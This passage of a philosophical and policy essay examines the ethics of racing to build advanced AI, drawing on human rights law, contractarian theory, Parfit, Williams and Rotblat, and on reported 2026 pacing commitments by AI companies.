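The right has a negative side, in that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life arbitrarily, including by means out of proportion to the aim. Druzin and colleagues say that no aim could justify building a system that escaped control and ended humanity. However, the prohibition binds only states, and Druzin and colleagues concede that private developers have no direct duty under international human rights law to guard against the threat. A 2011 United Nations document calls for companies to respect human rights, but it isn't legally binding.

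They therefore rely on the positive side, a state's duty to protect people from threats that others create. The main difficulty is uncertainty. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection for a threatened family, the European Court of Human Rights required a "real and immediate risk" that the authorities knew or should have known about. Nobody can show that extinction by AI is immediate. Druzin and colleagues answer that the law has since changed. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, interpreted the duty as covering "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody ends up dying. In a case that Torres Strait Islanders brought against Australia, the committee considered a rise in sea level 10 to 15 years away. The European Court has also applied the duty to dangerous activities such as running a waste site near people's homes.

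These cases are linked by the precautionary principle, which says that states should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious and irreversible harm. Druzin and colleagues regard it as a general principle of international law, so a state that hosts a dangerous AI project would have to set up rules for licensing and supervising it. The duty would also cover foreigners, because the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that states can be responsible for serious environmental damage that activities on their territory cause abroad. That would give the Nigerian farmer a claim against the government of A's country that its elections could not give him.

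The argument is plausible as an interpretation, but it extends the existing law. The committee endorsed precaution for environmental damage and climate change, and the Inter-American Court was also discussing the environment. Druzin and colleagues want developers to have to prove their systems are safe before selling them, but they admit that too few states accept this reading of the principle. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof this way in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay.

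Another familiar objection is that regulators would give up definite benefits to avoid a speculative danger. Druzin and colleagues reply that Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Even then, he requires regulators to choose the least costly means that will work.

Even if the legal argument succeeds, it isn't a case against racing. States have some freedom to choose how they protect life, so a government could license its developers, inspect them and still urge them to hurry. The critic would have to show that no licence could make the race safe enough. A government that wants faster development could also appeal to the same right on behalf of people whom AI might cure, and UNESCO already encourages states to use AI to protect life and health.

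Enforcement is weak in the two countries where it matters most, the United States and China. The United States is outside the European Court's jurisdiction and does not accept the Inter-American Court's. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues say that the right to life also binds states as customary law, but a citizen would have trouble finding a court in which to use it against either government. For now, the argument is most useful to people addressing a parliament or the public. It lets them ask for regulation as something the state owes to each person.

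### Hobbes, Gauthier and people with nothing to offer

Contractualism differs from contractarianism, the view that moral rules are those self-interested parties would agree to for mutual advantage. Scanlon, a contractualist, assumes that people want to be able to justify themselves to others. Contractarians try to do without that assumption, which makes their theory attractive to someone who has to argue with a ruthless competitor in AI development.

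In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described life without a government as a war of everyone against everyone. He argued that people in this war have reason to seek peace, and should give up their freedom to attack others if the others do the same. But someone who keeps his word while everyone else breaks theirs makes himself their prey. Hobbes therefore thought that people should always want to follow the rules of peace, but need to act on them only when doing so is safe. He expected it to be safe only under a sovereign strong enough to punish cheats.

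States have no sovereign above them, so on Hobbes's view A's government has little duty to hold back until it can count on B's government to do the same. The objection to racing then becomes an objection to rejecting a reliable agreement, and someone has to find a way to make the agreement reliable.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that self-interested people can keep agreements without a sovereign. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits him most at the time, so in a prisoner's dilemma he breaks his promise. A constrained maximiser keeps her promise if she expects her partner to keep his. If people can partly see each other's dispositions, constrained maximisers will find one another and share gains that they would never offer a known cheat, so being trustworthy can be in a person's own interest.

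The figures for A and B show how accurately each would need to judge the other. If both hold back, each gets 5.6 points more than from a race. If one fools the other into holding back alone, it gets 23.5 points more than from a race, and the other gets 20.7 fewer. If A thinks B is equally likely to be a constrained maximiser or a cheat, A does better as a constrained maximiser only if constrained maximisers recognise each other at least about eight times as often as a cheat fools one of them. If they recognised each other 80% of the time, a cheat would have to succeed no more than about 10% of the time. Secretive companies in rival countries are unlikely to judge each other that accurately without inspectors.

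Since the agreement is for mutual advantage, it protects people who have something to contribute or to withhold. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so A and B have a reason to listen to the Dutch that they don't have to listen to a fishing village in Malawi. If A and B agreed on a pace of development that suited them both and left everyone else with a 10% chance of dying, a contractarian could not say they had broken any agreement with the villagers.

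Gauthier does include a protection for weaker parties, adapted from John Locke. Nobody may better his own position by making someone else worse off than they would have been without him. If this rule applied to the villagers, it would count against racing, because A's work endangers people who would have been safer if A did not exist. But Gauthier bases the rule on what rational people would require before cooperating with one another. Where two groups have nothing to gain from cooperating, the stronger group lacks that reason to accept the rule. He acknowledged that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

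The villagers therefore have to rely on other people's sympathy and whatever power they can gather. Small countries sometimes get others to listen by acting together, as island states have done on climate change, and many countries together control minerals and markets that AI companies want. A contractarian can recommend that they organise, but on Scanlon's theory they don't have to become useful to others before their objections count. A woman in the village can reject a principle that exposes her to the risk for the same reasons as the 30-year-old in A's own country, and A owes them both the same justification.

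## Answering the claim that someone else will build it anyway

If the woman in the village asked for that justification, the head of A might reply that someone else will build the system whether or not A does. People use this reply to make three different claims: that A's stopping would change nothing, that it would make things worse because a more dangerous rival would win, and that nobody may blame A for what competition forces on it.

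A racer cannot consistently make all of these claims. If stopping would change nothing, it would not make things worse either. A racer who says that competition forced him to race usually admits that it would have been better to act otherwise. The critic should therefore find out which claim he is making before she answers.

### When stopping would change nothing

Developers are easiest to replace when several of them are about equally good. If developer A closed, many of its engineers would go to developer B, its investors would look for another AI company, and somebody else would buy its chips. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* of "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI. The head of A can say that stopping would ruin his company and leave the world as dangerous as before.

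In the running example, this would be true if the risk were 10% whether or not A joined B in the race. In the original figures, the risk is 8% when B races alone, so A's joining adds two percentage points, or 160 million expected deaths. B builds the system either way, but A's joining affects how closely pursued B feels and how much time B spends on safety.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). In one of his examples, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. They have doubts, so the following week each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit tells himself he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts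 as a fraction of a noticeable one. An engineer who contributes a thousandth of A's effort therefore can't treat her effect as zero.

Glover took the argument from replacement more seriously. If someone else really would do the same harm in the same way, a person who judges acts only by their consequences has to accept that refusing does not prevent the harm. But people often overlook the side effects of a refusal, including its influence on others.

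Derek Parfit thought that a person who makes no difference may still act wrongly. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither gunman made things worse for the victim, but it would be absurd to say that nobody wronged him. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

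Suppose, as Abraham and colleagues do, that one racer is enough to cause all the danger, so the risk is 10% whether one developer races or both do. If A and B both race, neither adds to the risk the other already creates, but together they raise it from 2% to 10%, which means 640 million more expected deaths. Parfit's principle lets a critic hold both responsible. It is less useful for telling A what to do now, since A would save nobody by stopping alone. The philosopher Frank Jackson argued that in such cases the group acts wrongly although neither member does. If he is right, the critic can object to the situation but not to A's conduct.

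Replaceability also reduces the credit that A can claim. In another of Parfit's examples, four people can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth person is ready to take anyone's place. If one of the four could save ten other people elsewhere, he should go, even though his equal share of the rescue would be 25 lives, because the fifth person would replace him and the miners would live anyway. Likewise, if B is certain to build the system, B will also produce the cures. So if the head of A tells the 30-year-old that someone else would have endangered her anyway, he should also admit that the 80-year-old would have been cured without him.

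### When the rival is more dangerous

Amodei writes that his company, Anthropic, could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist" by building AI carefully, publishing its safety methods and setting an example. He calls this a race to the top. As evidence, he says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Those companies, he says, then take more interest in the practice.

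He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic lowers the risk depends on which effect is larger, and stories about recruitment can't settle that. thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei concedes a company can also set an example from second place, though less powerfully. This concession weakens the case for staying in front.

Suppose again that B is careless, so that the risk is 12% if B races alone and 10% if A joins in. A's joining then prevents 160 million expected deaths, as many as it would cause if B were as careful as the original figures assume. Considering only deaths, A should join if the risk with B racing alone is above 10% and stay out if it is below.

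A has to estimate the chance that B is careless, with little access to B and a strong interest in a high answer. If A puts that chance at 60%, the expected risk from B alone is 10.4%, and joining appears to save 32 million lives in expectation. If A should have put it at 40%, joining adds 32 million expected deaths.

People slant such estimates even when they are trying to be accurate. In a 1993 experiment, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave students identical files on a lawsuit over a road accident, randomly assigned them to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side, and rewarded them for accurately guessing how much a judge had awarded. Students on the plaintiff's side guessed about $14,500 higher on average. Unlike the students, the heads of A and B also have different information. If each wrongly believes that the risk would be 12% if only the other raced, both will race to protect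 the world, and the risk will be 10% instead of the 8% it would have been if only one had raced.

A defender also has to justify the assumption that the risk stays at 10% when both race. Suppose the risk depends on whose system is finished first, and A and B are equally likely to finish first. If B's system carries a 12% risk, the combined risk is 10% only if A's carries 8%. A has to stay that careful while moving fast enough to beat B half the time. If A cuts corners until its own system also carries a 12% risk, its joining does not reduce the risk. The same is true if A's system carries a 10% risk but competition from A raises the risk from B's to 14%.

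Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist in poor health with small children, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with greater zeal. A utilitarian would probably advise George to accept. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, arguing that utilitarians treat George's deepest commitments as one more preference to weigh and hold him as responsible for what the other man would do as for what he does himself.

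George's case supports A less than it seems to. George would do good in the laboratory by working slowly, whereas A can reduce the danger only by finishing ahead of B, so it has to work as zealously as the other chemist would. Williams also didn't think that a person's integrity always comes first. In another of his examples, captors tell a traveller called Jim that they will kill twenty prisoners unless he shoots one himself, in which case they will free the other nineteen. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. A company that could reliably prevent 160 million expected deaths by racing would be in a similar position, but unlike Jim, A has to guess what will happen if it refuses.

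### Aschenbrenner's case for a democratic lead

A rival could develop AI with perfect care and still use it for worse ends. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that democracies must reach superintelligence first because of what a dictatorship would do with it. He expects that recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of months into a decisive military advantage. A dictator with that advantage could defeat other countries, and with machines as his soldiers and police, he would never have to fear a mutiny.

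Like Bostrom, Aschenbrenner values a lead because the leader can use some of it to slow down at the most dangerous moment. Amodei made a similar argument in February 2025, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. He wanted the United States to keep a two-year lead over China through export controls and use part of that time to work on safeguards. In January 2026 he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, Semafor reported.

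The running example shows how strong this argument is. With the earlier odds of finishing first, B has an 83% chance of winning without a catastrophe if it races alone, and a 45% chance if A races too. By joining, A makes B's victory about 38 points less likely and a catastrophe two points more likely. If B's victory always meant permanent tyranny, A should join if that tyranny would be more than about a nineteenth as bad as everyone's death. If B's victory meant tyranny one time in four, the tyranny would have to be more than about a fifth as bad as everyone's death to justify joining. Many reasonable people would think it at least that bad.

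But joining also makes A's victory about 36 percentage points more likely. If winning might let a few people seize power in A's own country, as Katzke and Futerman warn, that danger counts against joining at nearly the same rate. Aschenbrenner's argument is also much weaker when the alternative is for both sides to hold back. The chance that the world survives and B wins is then 49%, compared with 45% if both race, and racing lowers it only by making catastrophe eight points more likely. A mutual race would therefore be better than mutual restraint only if tyranny were more than twice as bad as extinction.

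Aschenbrenner would answer that mutual restraint isn't stable. A country that broke the agreement might reach superintelligence before the others could react, and fear of this would tempt everyone to break it. He would have the United States build a clear lead first, then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting controls. This is a serious objection to any treaty that nobody can verify. But his own plan has a similar weakness, because a country that expects to hear the terms only after it has lost has a strong reason to race harder. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a trailing state is likewise less willing to pause.

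### Rotblat and the reason that ran out

The physicist Joseph Rotblat once accepted the argument that a weapon should be built because a worse rival might build it. He believed that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using an atomic bomb, and he joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. In a 1985 essay, he recalled learning in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He asked to leave because he no longer had a reason to be there.

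Nobody else at Los Alamos left on those grounds. Some colleagues told Rotblat they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared for their careers.

The Manhattan Project finished the bomb without Rotblat, so his departure is poor evidence that one person can stop a race. It is better evidence of what it means to race only because of a rival. Rotblat knew which fact about Germany his work depended on, and he stopped when that fact changed. The head of A should likewise say in advance what he would have to learn about B to stop, and then try to find it out. Otherwise, if B stops being a danger, he may find another reason to continue, as the physicists did when Japan took Germany's place.

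Rotblat also had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his refusal had little chance to influence them. Jacob Coxon, a scientist who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, publicly warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Within about a week, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for slower development. Amodei gave other reasons for his change of mind, and nobody can say how much Coxon contributed. Still, this is the kind of side effect Glover had in mind. Anthropic can hire another scientist to do Coxon's work, but that will not undo any effect his warning had.

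### Blaming the competition

A company in the AI race may admit the harm but deny that it is to blame. Suppose company A would gladly hold back, but would lose its staff, its customers and eventually its influence if it did so alone. It seems unfair to demand that the most conscientious company ruin itself and leave its market to the least conscientious.

Employers have made this argument before, sometimes honestly. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, told the British government that competition prevented them from limiting children's working hours. They did not believe an agreement among manufacturers would work, so they asked for a law. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries the following year. The children's hours were wrong even before the law, but competition was a better excuse for these firms than for others because they were trying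 to remove the pressure they complained of. If they had campaigned against the law, they would have been helping to maintain that pressure.

Competition is a worse excuse for deceiving people. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max aircraft under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. Competition from Airbus may have left Boeing little time, but Boeing was still responsible for hiding the limitations.

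### A fear that comes true when everyone acts on it

Companies that race also help to create the rivals they fear. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company called OpenMind that builds a computer emulation of a human brain, probably a conscious one, and mistreats it while making it safe. OpenMind might argue that if it took the time to treat the emulation well, less ethical companies would overtake it. Bradley and Saad call this reasoning "perversely self-fulfilling" because if every company acted on it, they would promote the competition they fear, and they would have less to fear if they all disregarded it. They add that a front runner like OpenMind has a special burden to avoid contributing to such a race.

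Bradley and Saad are writing about the mistreatment of artificial minds, but developers who risk extinction reason in the same way. Bradley and Saad also caution that this feature "may not decisively show" that the reasoning is unacceptable. They are right to be cautious, because B may still follow the reasoning even if A disregards it, and if B is careless, it is dangerous whatever its reason for racing.

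For more on the ethics of technological races, they refer readers to Parfit and to the philosopher Donald Regan. Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if the aims it gives each person are achieved less well when everyone successfully follows it than when nobody does. He considers this a fault in a morality, because people are meant to follow a morality together. He does not think it refutes the view that each person should pursue his own interests, because that view concerns what is rational for an individual.

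His main target was the common-sense duty to favour one's own children. Suppose two parents can each save either their own child from a small harm or the other's child from a larger one. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the larger harm. Governments that put their own citizens first face the same problem in an AI race. If the governments of A and B both race to protect their people, the people of both countries face a 10% risk of death when it could have been 2%.

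Parfit's argument gives the two governments a reason to change their policies together, but it leaves open what A should do while B refuses. Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) suggests that people should find out who else is willing to cooperate, and then do their part in the best plan open to that group, given how everyone else will behave. If three of five developers are willing to hold back, the refusal of the other two does not entitle the three to give up. They should work out whether they can lower the danger by acting together, perhaps by sharing safety research or lobbying for a law.

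### "I will hold back if you do"

A developer that wants to cooperate can offer to hold back if its rivals do, which satisfies Hobbes's demand that people be willing to keep the peace when others are. But two developers could both make this offer sincerely and keep their word while continuing to race, because neither has yet seen the other hold back. One of them has to hold back first, or they have to agree on a date or an event that obliges both to stop.

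In June 1963, without waiting for a treaty, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months, the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. An earlier moratorium had collapsed in 1961, when the Soviets resumed testing. Kennedy risked little by trying again, because American instruments could detect tests in the atmosphere and the United States could resume its own.

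In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose obliging AI companies to pause certain work each time a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer pauses first, the other developers pause related work when they learn of the failure, and they all resume only when adequate precautions are in place. Companies don't have to guess whether their rivals will choose to be cautious, though somebody still has to check that they have paused.

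Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over a competitor. The worse-rival argument offers some support for this change, since a company that pauses without a lead may let a less careful one go ahead. But the argument applies only when the rival is more dangerous, and the policy's the condition does not require that. If B is as careful as A, A's racing adds 160 million expected deaths however close the contest is. Anthropic may also seldom have a significant lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

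In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development. He explains that a slowdown made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He does not propose a halt, because he thinks refusing to build AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Limits on speed would have to wait for companies in democracies to coordinate, partly with government help, and later for agreements with authoritarian states.

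Amodei also wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He was discussing an international speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. But if he is right about how little advantage would be lost, a leading company needs less assurance from its rivals before it starts to slow down.

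Other company leaders welcomed the essay. Altman promised evaluators similar access and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saw the "right path forward" in it. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model from customers would do little about Amodei's main worry, that companies will use their models internally to build more capable ones.

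The governments were less welcoming. Trump refused to slow down, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the plan an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Beijing had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He was in effect asking China to hold back voluntarily while asking his own government to restrain it regardless. The Toda Peace Institute replied that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, governance must extend beyond a coalition of democracies. It recommends drawing on arms control to design verification that works between rivals who distrust each other.

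### What followed by December

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. Anthropic had also barred each newly trained frontier model from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wanted Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Dozens of engineers had moved from expanding the models' capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were moving, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to make up for part of the delay.

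He puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, so Anthropic has used some of the time that defenders of a lead say it should provide, without an assurance that its rivals would follow. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Freedom Bunker reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

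Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. Nobody outside saw the original date, and the company alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough to resume. The blogger accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay in the documents for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. In June the same blogger had written that an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival did the same, "never has to be kept". That criticism was fair, since one rival's refusal would release every company from the pledge. The November delay does not depend on other companies, but Anthropic can still end it at its own discretion.

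thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He explains that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Only the point about authoritarian states depends on what rivals do. If the other two would lead him to continue even after everybody else had agreed to stop, then the claim that someone else will build it is not what decides the matter, and a critic should argue with him about safety and benefits.

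### What a critic can ask of a racer whose rivals continue

If B refuses every offer and A keeps racing, a critic who accepts that A cannot safely stop alone can still ask a lot of A, because B does not dictate everything A does.

She can ask A to support laws that would bind both developers. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that developers publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder. They would also have to hire independent evaluators, who would be rated and assigned under a system meant to keep developers from choosing the most lenient ones. In his November essay, Amodei opposed using a federal law to stop states from going further, and said that complying with regulations should not shield companies from liability. A company can easily support rules it already follows, so the critic should give more credit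 for supporting a rule that would slow it down.

She can also ask A to let outsiders check its claims. thezvi writes that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that the labs promised, partly because the labs have intellectual property to protect. A could register its planned training dates with an auditor. The auditor could then confirm a delay without publishing secrets, which would answer part of the complaint about Anthropic's six weeks.

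A should also not lobby against restraint, directly or through a trade association. It may oppose a badly drafted bill, but should then say what it would support instead. If A helps defeat every rule that would bind B, it can no longer argue that B's freedom leaves it no choice.

Racers can fairly answer some of these criticisms. Critics sometimes condemn a company for resisting regulation, then accuse it of serving itself when it asks for regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears that the leading labs will write rules that shut out newcomers, and that Amodei has given no thought to controlling the regulators. These are good reasons for someone other than Anthropic to write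 the rules, but they do not show that Anthropic should have kept quiet. A company may also reasonably ask its critics to say beforehand what they would accept as a sincere step.

Companies in the race can also say that some demands are beyond their power. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. A company may also refuse to show evaluators secrets that would help a competitor, provided the evaluators can still check its safety work.

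The critic must concede the most if A does all that she asks and an independent body confirms that B, racing alone, would carry a 12% risk. By racing too, A would lower the danger to everyone alive, including the woman in the village, from 12% to 10%. The critic can still agree with Williams that an engineer who objects to the work need not take part. She can also insist that A keep its own system as safe as the 10% estimate requires. But she cannot ask A to hold back for the villagers' sake, because that would put them in more danger. She should take their complaint to B, and to the governments that could stop B but have not.
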